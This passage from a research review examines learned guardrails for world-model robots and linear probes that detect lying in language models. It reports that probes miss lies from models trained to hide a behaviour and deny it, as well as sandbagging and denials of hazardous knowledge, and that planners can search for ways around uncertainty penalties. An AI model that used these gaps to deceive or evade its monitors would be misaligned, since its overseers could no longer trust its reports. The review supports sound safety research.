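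In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes frames the question about fixed costs as a dilemma. Suppose an AI learns what is good from some source of labels. If the designers keep training it on new labels, it will eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises it. If the designers stop training it on new labels, the AI still learns about the world, and the old labels gradually lose their meaning.

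Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, because human values already work that way. This is nearly the opposite of LeCun's immutable cost, and it loses some of the benefit of auditing a frozen guardrail.

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes also discusses what the cost should contain. He thinks that rewarding an AI only for other people's pleasure would lead back to the heroin drips. He would add a reward for human approval, hoping the AI would come to take pride in being honest and helpful. To build either reward, engineers would have to find and label the concepts of human emotions inside a learned model, which is the grounding problem again. He favours an AI that enjoys working out the truth and sharing it with people, but only because the other plans seem worse, and he expects this one to fail too.

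Byrnes works full-time on the problem and wants to solve it, but still has no cost he trusts, which supports his 2023 claim. But he wants a cost that would hold in a machine capable of overpowering humanity. A robot that can only fetch, carry and speak gives its planner far fewer ways to find an error in the cost, so designers could reasonably accept weaker evidence that the cost would hold.

### Penalising unfamiliar plans

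If the trouble comes from plans unlike the training data, one solution is to penalise those plans. In a footnote, Byrnes called this idea promising but thought its most obvious versions would cripple a system's ability to learn, make new connections and do research.

Seo and colleagues tested such a penalty on latent safety filters. Their first example, a simulated car, shows why one might be necessary. The world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one of the forbidden regions. When given actions that would drive the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it, so the filter could treat a dangerous plan as harmless.

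To measure unfamiliarity, they trained several networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. If $u$ is the amount of disagreement, the new failure margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the original margin, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. A state now counts as a failure if it looks unsafe or if the networks disagree too much about how the robot would get there. The filter uses this margin to look ahead in the usual way, so it also steers away from states that lead to unfamiliar ones.

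The researchers set $\varepsilon$ by conformal calibration on familiar recordings, which limits how often the filter flags something familiar as new. This calibration sets no limit on how many dangerous new plans the filter accepts, because nobody has examples of them to calibrate on.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold $\varepsilon$. In a car test whose training data contained only safe drives, the calibrated filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and accepted 93 per cent of safe ones. Raising $\varepsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent. Lowering $\varepsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it accepted to 85 per cent.

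A harder test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions as percentages.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
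| Known failures and a cruder measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Adding disagreement cut failures from 30 to 20 per cent, but the filter replaced about five times as many actions, and unfinished runs rose from 1 to 8 per cent. The cruder measure, which doesn't separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left so many runs unfinished that the arm succeeded less often than with no filter.

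The experiment also supports Byrnes's point about search, because a filter searches too when it picks a backup action to rescue the robot. Seo and colleagues found that the filter without the disagreement term exploited errors in its own value function: it overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and so proposed unsafe ones.

A more hopeful result came from a filter trained only on successful runs, which treated anything unfamiliar as unsafe. It reduced failures from 41 to 28 per cent, which suggests that designers can block some harms they never thought to label. For example, a filter like this might stop a robot from pushing an armchair against a wall switch because the robot had never done so and couldn't predict the result confidently.

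### The cost of refusing to explore

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives a rough indication of how much useful learning such a penalty would prevent. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on simulated control tasks, using most of a dataset of 427 hours of video. They found three kinds of hallucination and attribute all of them mainly to gaps in the data. In the first, the encoder represented an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. In the second, the predicted future hardly depended on the action. In the third, the prediction drifted into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in the video game Pong.

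They developed three warning signals that need no labels. Across 9,000 test sequences, higher signals correlated with worse predictions (rank correlation of about 0.80). They then had a planner look for action sequences with a high signal and carry them out, so that the world model could learn from the results. After 50 such runs on each of ten new tasks, the average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale where 1 is best. Training on an expert's runs gave a score of 0.362.

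A penalty on unfamiliar plans would have discouraged these runs. The gain is uncertain because the final test used only three episodes per task and all the tasks were simulated, but the result fits Byrnes's warning. The penalty also conflicts with the curiosity term in LeCun's intrinsic cost, which rewards a machine for seeking out new situations. Designers could let a robot explore in a simulator or laboratory and apply the penalty only in people's homes. This compromise is sensible for a household robot but of little use for a system whose job is to invent things.

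### Predictions that are confidently wrong

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The training data did not cover the area, but the networks still agreed with one another, presumably because they had all learned the car's normal speed. The disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Hansen and Wang tested the correlation only on recordings from tasks the model had trained on, so their signals might have the same problem.

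Cao and Bansal's own filter uses errors that the robot has already observed. At each step it compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder produces from the new image. The recent errors determine a radius $r$, and the filter replaces the safety value of the next predicted state with the lowest value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\| \le r} V(z).$$

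When predictions are accurate, $r$ is small and the filter rarely intervenes. As predictions get worse, the filter guards against the worst case across a wider range of states. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

Finding that minimum requires a search over a frozen network, and this search can produce false alarms as easily as a planner's search can produce false reassurance. To limit these false alarms, Cao and Bansal cap the radius, because a large one would include latent states that correspond to no physically possible situation.

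They also tested the filter on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs. When the world model received images ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others. When the arm jerked suddenly, Seo and colleagues' filter also did well.

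In a separate simulation, a robot arm had to carry a globe past a vase while the researchers disrupted the world model's timing. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, although it too left more runs unfinished than it had before the disruption.

Their theorem gives less assurance than these results might suggest. It limits the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, that limit approaches 45 per cent in a long run, and it holds with a probability of only 75 per cent. The theorem covers prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee. The method also responds only after an error appears. A robot can pull back when a dustpan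 tilts unexpectedly, but it would respond too late if the first sign of an error were that the woman had swallowed the wrong tablet.

### Harm that causes no surprise

Both kinds of filter check for errors in the world model, but a cost can also be wrong about a future that the world model predicts correctly. The medicine robot has seen the woman asleep in her chair on many evenings. If it plans to give her a sedative, the networks may all predict that she will soon be asleep, and the next image will match that prediction. Neither the disagreement nor the prediction error rises, and a network trained on ratings of people's faces may score her as content.

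Designers could also train several cost networks and treat disagreement among them as a danger sign. This would help with scenes the raters never saw, but not with her sleeping face, because the raters would have seen many sleeping people and marked nearly all of them as comfortable.

A planner can also search for ways around an uncertainty penalty. Neither Seo and colleagues nor Cao and Bansal tested their filters against a planner that was trying to get past them. The actions in their tests came from human operators, recorded runs, or controllers trained to do the task without regard to the filter. This is a fair way to test a filter that checks a separate controller's actions, but LeCun would put the guardrail inside the planner's search, which is a harder test.

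## Does the learned state contain what the cost needs?

A woman whom the robot has sedated can look just like a woman who has dozed off in her chair. If the encoder gives both scenes the same latent state, no improvement to the guardrail can separate them. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$ and any cost $G$,

$$E(x) = E(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(E(x)) = G(E(x')).$$

If two scenes have the same latent state, $G$ gives them the same cost, whether an engineer wrote $G$ by hand, trained it on a million labels or derived it from a formula for harm. A translator that puts latent states into words would describe both scenes identically. Looking further ahead would not help, because the world model would predict the same future for both. Warning signals that depend only on the latent state and the action would also be equal.

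If the latent state is the same for one tablet (the right dose) as for two (an overdose), the designer can only choose between a guardrail that permits both and one that blocks both.

Information the cost needs can be lost in two places. If the camera never recorded it, the robot needs another sensor. If the encoder discarded it, a different encoder could recover it from the same images.

### A block in a maze

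Mootz and colleagues measured how much more cautious a guardrail must be when the latent state is poor. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. In each run, the researchers put a block on one of the maze's seven free squares at random. The encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The block appears only in the images, so the guardrail can react to it only if the encoder keeps that information in the latent state.

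Each action is a series of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the ball would hit a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows them.

The researchers compared three sources of information for the filter. The first was the planner's latent state, 192 numbers from a JEPA trained without safety labels. The second came from the same model trained with an additional term that rewarded it for predicting the labels. The third was a separate encoder that received the same images, was trained only on safety data and produced 20 numbers.

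Mootz and colleagues sorted the recorded actions into cells, each holding similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. For example, if 60 of 100 safe actions are in cells with no hazards, 30 share a cell with one hazard, and 10 share a cell with nine hazards, the overlap is 40 per cent.

They prove that the overlap is the lowest possible rate of needless refusals for a filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including any safe actions in it, but can accept every other cell. In the example, it must refuse 40 of the 100 safe actions.

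The filters tested in the maze were less crude. Each used a trained classifier whose output could vary within a cell, with a threshold set by conformal calibration to miss at most 2 per cent of hazards. The results are percentages.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97 | 30 | 15 | 39 |
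| Planner's latent state, trained with safety labels | 94–96 | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 16 | 3 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals that the block had not cut off, but the ball hit a wall in 37 per cent of all runs and the block in 11 per cent. With the safety encoder, those collision rates fell to 6 and 1 per cent. The filter on the planner's latent state also prevented most collisions, but largely by stopping the ball. In 61 per cent of runs with a reachable goal, the ball neither hit anything nor reached the goal.

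All three filters missed about 2 per cent of hazards overall, the rate they were calibrated for, but the filter on the planner's latent state missed 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused. The calibration limits only the average miss rate across all kinds of hazard, and most of the maze's hazards evidently involved walls, which a filter can anticipate from the ball's position. A household guardrail could meet its overall limit by catching nearly all collisions while missing a large share of false statements about medicine.

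The clearest evidence that the encoder had discarded the block's position came from 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block's position differed, so the action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. In the planner's latent state, the typical distance between the two scenes was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. With the safety encoder, it classified both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of pairs.

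The exact overlap percentages depend on the grid, although the ranking barely does. The average cell held about 107 recorded actions, and 17 per cent of all recorded actions were hazards, so even a latent state with no useful information would have had a hazard in almost every cell. With twice as many groups of latent states, the overlap was 84 to 86 per cent for the planner's latent state and 37 per cent for the safety encoder.

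The refusal rates don't depend only on missing information either. When given the true positions of the ball and the block, the same small classifier still refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than it did with the safety encoder. A small classifier apparently works better when the encoder has arranged the information in a form it can easily use.

These results come from one maze and one world model, and the researchers trained each version of the planner's latent state only once. They also report only one weight for the safety labels in the joint training, and a larger weight might have preserved the block. The calibration used random actions, so the 2 per cent limit doesn't formally cover the actions a planner selects.

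### What prediction training can discard

A model trained to predict the future could still leave an obstacle out of its learned state. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that JEPA training permits omissions at least as serious. They study unstable modes, which are directions in which a small deviation keeps growing unless the system corrects it. The tilt of a pole balanced on a moving cart is an example.

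Consider a system with two quantities and one action $a$:

$$u_{t+1} = 1.2\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t.$$

If no action counteracts it, $u$ grows by a fifth at every step, while $s$ shrinks towards zero. If the encoder keeps only $s$, the next latent state is exactly half the current one plus the action, so the prediction error is zero. Training also requires the latent states to be normally distributed. If $s$ is normally distributed, the encoder can meet that requirement by rescaling it.

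The training loss is therefore as low as it can be, even though the learned state omits $u$. A controller that receives only $s$ will detect no problem and do nothing. If $u$ starts at 0.01, it passes 90 after 50 steps. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, a controller working from the latent state can stabilise the real system if and only if every unstable mode remains visible in that state.

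The proposed remedy is to make the model reconstruct the actions from the latent states at the beginning and end of a sequence. In the example, the first and last values of $s$ are not enough to recover two successive actions, because they give one equation with two unknowns. Adding $u$ gives the second equation, so the encoder has to keep $u$. More generally, if the actions are varied enough and the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder cannot discard any direction that the actions can reach within the sequence.

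In a simulated pole-balancing test with camera images, a classical feedback controller succeeded in none of ten trials with standard training and in all ten with action reconstruction. A simulated walking robot averaged 9.15 metres with action reconstruction and less than a metre without it. But planners that searched over action sequences balanced the pole in at least nine of ten trials even with standard training. The encoder had evidently kept enough information about the pole for these planners, so what the theorem describes can happen but doesn't always.

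Action reconstruction probably doesn't help much with guardrails, because it preserves only information about what the system's actions can change. Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's latent state in their maze with action reconstruction, and it still lost the block's position. This makes sense because no push moves the block, and its position reveals little about which pushes the ball received. The medicine robot's actions move tablets, so reconstructing those actions might preserve the number of tablets in the woman's hand. But the actions don't change her prescription or her allergies, which the guardrail needs just as much.

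*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about a probabilistic version of the architecture. It proves that the latent states can contain everything needed for optimal control without the model having to reconstruct images, and in a toy experiment the model filtered out noisy distractions. This is compatible with the result by Toso and colleagues, because a training method can produce a sufficient state even if its loss function doesn't guarantee one. Whether a state is sufficient also depends on the task, so a state that is sufficient for carrying a medicine bottle may omit the dose printed on it.

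### What the camera never recorded

An encoder cannot retain information that its sensors do not capture. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Matthew Kim, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy, tests this with a real robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter should lift the pan before the wax exceeds 72 °C. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed to lift it in 85 per cent of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

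To measure how much an image reveals about safety, the researchers used mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the label, safe or unsafe, $X$ is the observation and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. A probe trained on the encoder's output gave an estimated lower bound on the ratio of 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for the infrared camera.

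Plain accuracy would have hidden most of this difference. The probe on ordinary images was right 87 per cent of the time, mainly because most of the images were safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, was only 63 per cent, and guessing would score 50. An inspector who checked only a harm detector's plain accuracy could easily approve one that recognises little harm.

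Sometimes the camera shows a failure clearly but gives no warning of it. In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera could easily see spilled rice but could not see whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the short action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

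Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tried two repairs that still let the robot operate with only an ordinary camera. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the camera images still revealed little about the temperature. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan is safe, but it acted earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. This success suggests that adding a safety signal to a world model's training can help more than it did in the maze.

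For the rice, the threshold at which the filter stops the pour was calibrated. With a full bottle, the camera-only filter and the filter that also used touch each let through 14 per cent of pours, close to the 12 per cent target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch let through 60 per cent of pours and the camera-only filter let through 18 per cent.

Deception would often be a problem of this kind for a household robot. V-JEPA 2, the model behind the robot arm described at the outset, learned from video frames. If the robot lies and tells the woman to take two tablets instead of one, the frames may be identical to those after a truthful answer until she reaches for the second tablet. A model without sound would have the same latent state after the lie as after the truth.

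### Reading deception in language models

The best evidence on whether deception can be detected from a network's activations comes from language models, because researchers can instruct them to give false answers to questions the models otherwise answer correctly.

The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum

$$s = w \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers at one layer of the network, averaged over the words of an answer, and $w$ is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe flags the answer if $s$ is above a threshold.

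In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained such probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The test data included role-playing scenarios, two sets of answers about insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the headline result was that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

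Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold incorrectly. It used the scores of individual words, pooled across all the harmless answers, instead of one average score per answer. With the correct threshold, the detection rate on the role-playing data fell from 96 to 73 per cent. That is still a strong signal, but the drop shows how much a frozen detector's performance depends on its threshold.

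### Whether the probes transfer

A guardrail has to recognise lies unlike those in its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for a language model with 8 billion parameters on Apollo's role-playing data and tested it on the other three sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on the insider-trading sets and 0.61 on the sandbagging set.

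Probes trained directly on each new set scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information was present in the model's internal numbers. Yoo and Skapars then searched for a small group of directions in those numbers, 8 to 15 on average, that worked on the new data. A probe trained on role-playing but restricted to those directions did almost as well as one trained on the new data. But the search needed labelled examples of the new kind of lie. When a language model chose the directions by reading descriptions of them, the score rose to 0.88 on the weaker insider-trading set but only to 0.66 on sandbagging.

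Lies that models are trained to tell seem harder to detect than lies they are instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, such as knowing the user's gender while claiming not to. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, because a model that believes its false statement isn't lying. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 85 per cent on instructed lies to 52 per cent on these models. For a new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", accuracy fell from 81 to 65 per cent.

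The threshold explains part of this failure. On the trained liars, the Apollo-style probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary answers, no longer separated the two. A frozen guardrail has the same weakness because it needs a fixed threshold, not just a ranking.

The best detector on the models trained to lie was another language model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent. This figure probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the researchers had selected training examples whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. More encouragingly, across 31 models instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

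*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest transfer test, which closely resembles the pairs of scenes in the maze. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. In the hardest part, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. On one model, 78 lies and 112 honest answers consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," which was a lie only when the model knew the answer.

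Standard probes did badly on such denials. One had an AUROC of 0.12 on the whole set, so it usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a detector for whether the model knew the answer. They gave the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each question, and took the difference between the two groups' average internal states. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

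So some models' internal states do differ between a lie and an honest answer in the same words, but detecting that difference reliably is hard. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model.

Other results are better. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes failed when the text's style changed, but training on varied styles raised the AUROC to about 0.98 on unseen styles. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly, even when the prompts were equal in length. The probe's transfer between model families was less certain after controlling for length.

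These studies suggest that probes can carry over to new styles and languages more easily than to new kinds of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best single probe improved detection only slightly, but matching probes to types of deception could improve it about three times as much. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors fail most when the conversation doesn't reveal the lie. Designers could run several probes side by side, but they would have to know which types of deception to expect.

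Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only statements that the speaker takes to be false, and the medicine robot's guardrail has to cover more than that. If the robot speaks through a language model, engineers could attach a probe to that model and block many direct lies. The probe would probably miss the true but misleading statement that the pillbox is empty. It would also miss a planner misleading the woman by moving a lamp in front of the switch, because that involves no statement.

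### World models trained on video

A literature search found no test of deception, or of harm as a general concept, in a world model trained on video. Researchers usually test such models on physical events. The survey *World Models* reports that V-JEPA 2 identified 77.3 per cent of actions correctly on a test of motion understanding, and also gives a score for anticipating what people in kitchens will do next. *FLaRA* (2026) predicts future latent states to anticipate traffic accidents, which are harmful but have an obvious physical form.

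*Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) is the closest test of harm. It studied three models, including VLA-JEPA, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Vo and Phung showed the models about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, for example by dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. At each moment, they measured how unusual the change in the model's internal state was compared with changes in the calm part of the videos.

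The changes in the vision and language parts were most unusual when the harm became visible. But harm usually involves sudden movement. When Vo and Phung compared moments with similar motion and similar changes in appearance, the difference shrank to about a third. The remaining difference could be a response to danger or to something else the controls missed, and Vo and Phung do not claim that the models recognise danger.

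They also checked where each model would first move the robot's gripper. When told to "complete the household task", the models mostly moved it towards the danger. They didn't compare this with calm scenes, so the result doesn't show that danger influenced the movement. It does suggest that a model's internal state can change without making its actions safer.

*Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes a problem with a common test, in which researchers attach a language model to a video encoder and ask it what is happening. The answer may be correct because the language model has learned what usually happens in kitchens, even if the encoder's output contains little about the event. A better test would compare pairs of videos, like the scene pairs in the maze. Actors could film the same visit twice, with the robot handing over the prescribed tablet in one version and a similar-looking wrong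 one in the other. If the two latent states were practically the same, no guardrail on that state could catch the mistake.

### What a separate safety encoder gives up

The maze results make a separate safety encoder look attractive. Engineers can also freeze such an encoder while the world model keeps learning, because it doesn't share the planner's latent state. This would remove Byrnes's worry that new training could change the meaning of the numbers that a fixed cost takes as input.

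But the guardrail no longer uses the planner's own world model, which gives up a major part of LeCun's design. A guardrail trained on the safety encoder's output $z_s$ cannot score the planner's predicted states during the search, because those states are in different coordinates. Engineers could train a network to convert $z$ into $z_s$, but it could not recover a block that $z$ had already lost.

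In the maze, the guardrail therefore evaluated one proposed action at a time from the current images, and it could only accept the action or brake. That is enough when braking is safe. But the medicine robot might need to predict that a conversation at six o'clock will lead to an overdose at nine. For that, engineers would have to train a second world model that predicts how $z_s$ changes after each action. They could then put the guardrail back inside the search, but they would have two world models to train and check, and their predictions might conflict.

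Using a separate encoder also loses much of the benefit of learning from unlabelled video, which is supposed to give a JEPA a general understanding of the world that designers can use for any purpose, including safety. The maze's safety encoder kept information about the block because its training labels marked collisions with the block as hazards. A household version might discard the name on a pill bottle if nobody had labelled cases in which the wrong name led to harm.

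## Does training a guardrail amount to learning human values?

A safety encoder like the one in the maze keeps what its labels depend on, so the people who supply the labels largely decide what a trained guardrail can detect. LeCun presents the guardrail as a fixed module that engineers can build without first working out everything people care about. But if they have to train it on human judgements, a critic can argue that the plan collapses into value learning:

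1. Nobody can write an adequate test for harm by hand.
2. The guardrail therefore has to learn harm from human judgements.
3. Those judgements weigh goods against one another, such as a patient's health against her comfort.
4. A guardrail that reproduces the judgements has therefore learned human values, with all the difficulties of learning them.

If this argument is right, a trained guardrail is a poor safeguard against wrong objectives, because the guardrail would be about as hard to get right as the objectives.

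### What makes values hard to learn

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function that assigns a value to every outcome they care about. In standard value learning, an AI system builds its own version of that function from the person's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning human values as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. If she wants coffee every morning, the robot's learned goal should be that she gets coffee, not that the robot gets coffee.

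Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. People may also reveal little about their values when they just do what is best for themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she acted as though the robot didn't exist, she would make two paperclips. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and if it didn't know how strongly, its best response would be to make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 48. If she instead makes one of each to signal that she only slightly prefers paperclips, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Recordings of nurses at work may similarly leave out things the nurses would have shown a robot they were teaching.

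*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a difficulty that would arise even with a perfectly rational person. People care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, and they want the stranger to be happy, not just look happy. A learner therefore has to find out what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to the things in the person's model. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if its news broadcasts show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

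If the woman's daughter rated the medicine robot's visits from video, its guardrail could fail in the same way and learn to penalize only overdoses that are visible on camera.

Wentworth thinks pointing to the right things is conceptually harder than the part about values. This complicates the collapse argument, since a guardrail could avoid weighing goods and still have to solve the pointing problem. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), notes that the framing assumes an interest in something like value learning. But a guardrail against deception has to pick out the woman's beliefs in the world model, even if its designers don't call that value learning.

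### Whether harm has to be learned from judgements

Engineers can write the test by hand for some kinds of harm, using a force limit or parking rules like JEPA-Shield's, so the claim that nobody can is false in those cases. The claim is much more plausible for harm in general, where even the counterfactual formula requires someone to supply a measure of welfare.

Even when engineers can't write a test that the robot could use, the labels don't have to come from anyone's judgement. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, point out that designers can label examples automatically using a definition of safety that the robot cannot apply while it is working. For instance, counting the tablets left in the box the next morning could show how many the robot had taken out. A network trained on those counts would learn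 to predict a number, and nobody would have to judge whether the woman was better off.

### Drawing a line instead of ranking everything

When designers do need human judgements, those judgements often involve weighing competing goods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) says that many safety constraints reflect trade-offs between criteria. Even flying a small drone across a room involves such trade-offs. Feldman or a co-author watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, some of them because the drone passed too close above a table. How close is too close depends on how much one values a direct route, and the paper acknowledges that such judgements are subjective.

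But the guardrail may not have to do the weighing itself. Town officials weigh travel time against accidents when they set a speed limit, but a device that keeps cars within the limit needs only the number. A guardrail can likewise reproduce the limits people set without representing their reasons.

Sorting outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable also takes less information than ranking them. People can sort 100 outcomes with at most 100 yes-or-no answers. To rank them from best to worst by comparing pairs, they may need at least $\log_2(100!)$ answers, or about 525, and the ranking still doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. More importantly, people who disagree about the best way to spend an evening may still agree that nobody should force a tablet into a woman's mouth.

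A fixed limit suits only the circumstances people designed it for. A speed limiter, for example, would slow down even a driver taking someone to hospital.

Research on inferring constraints from behaviour supports the idea that constraints can be simpler to learn than human values. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) argues that a simple reward plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more concisely than a complicated reward. For example, if people walk around an obstacle, a learner can assume that they want to reach the other side and infer only where they won't go.

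*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so methods that infer constraints from behaviour generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If a nurse never gives a certain tablet before breakfast, a rule may forbid it, or she may just prefer to do it later. To tell which, the learner needs to know what she would gain by giving it earlier, which is part of what value learning tries to find out. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds that the preferences people express in practice reflect an unknown mixture of objectives. Asking labellers directly whether something is unsafe reduces this problem, provided that they judge safety separately from their other likes and dislikes.

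### The same mathematics, used differently

The strongest formal support for the collapse argument comes from Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Methods for inferring constraints usually start with a known reward $r$, learn a cost $c$ and also adjust a multiplier $\lambda$, so that the expert's behaviour looks best under

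$$r - \lambda c.$$

If the learner may choose any positive multiple of a cost, it can choose $\lambda c$ directly, so it doesn't need a separate multiplier. It can look for a single cost that makes the expert's behaviour look best under $r - c$. Hugessen and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, inferring the constraint is "simply an instance of" inverse reinforcement learning. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks.

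The theorem shows that the same procedure can learn a constraint and a reward, but not that the results are equally useful in new situations. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where one works better than the other. In a version with numbers added, a shortcut through a forbidden place earns 2, a detour earns 1, and the expert takes the detour. A learned penalty of 1.5 explains the choice, because it reduces the shortcut's value to 0.5. In a new setting, the shortcut earns 2.5 and the detour earns 0.5. The shortcut is worth 1 after the penalty, so the planner takes it. A learned ban would still keep the planner out of the forbidden place.

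Yue and colleagues found the same difference in four small grid worlds. When they changed the rewards and made movement less predictable, the learned penalties led to unsafe behaviour, while the learned constraints kept the agent safe. The constraints were harder to learn. The bound on the number of samples needed to learn them is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. The safety guarantee applies only to strict constraints, and only where the same actions are forbidden in both settings.

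A trained guardrail can avoid one of the main difficulties of learning values, which is finding the right weight to give harm relative to everything else, but only if designers use the guardrail as a constraint.

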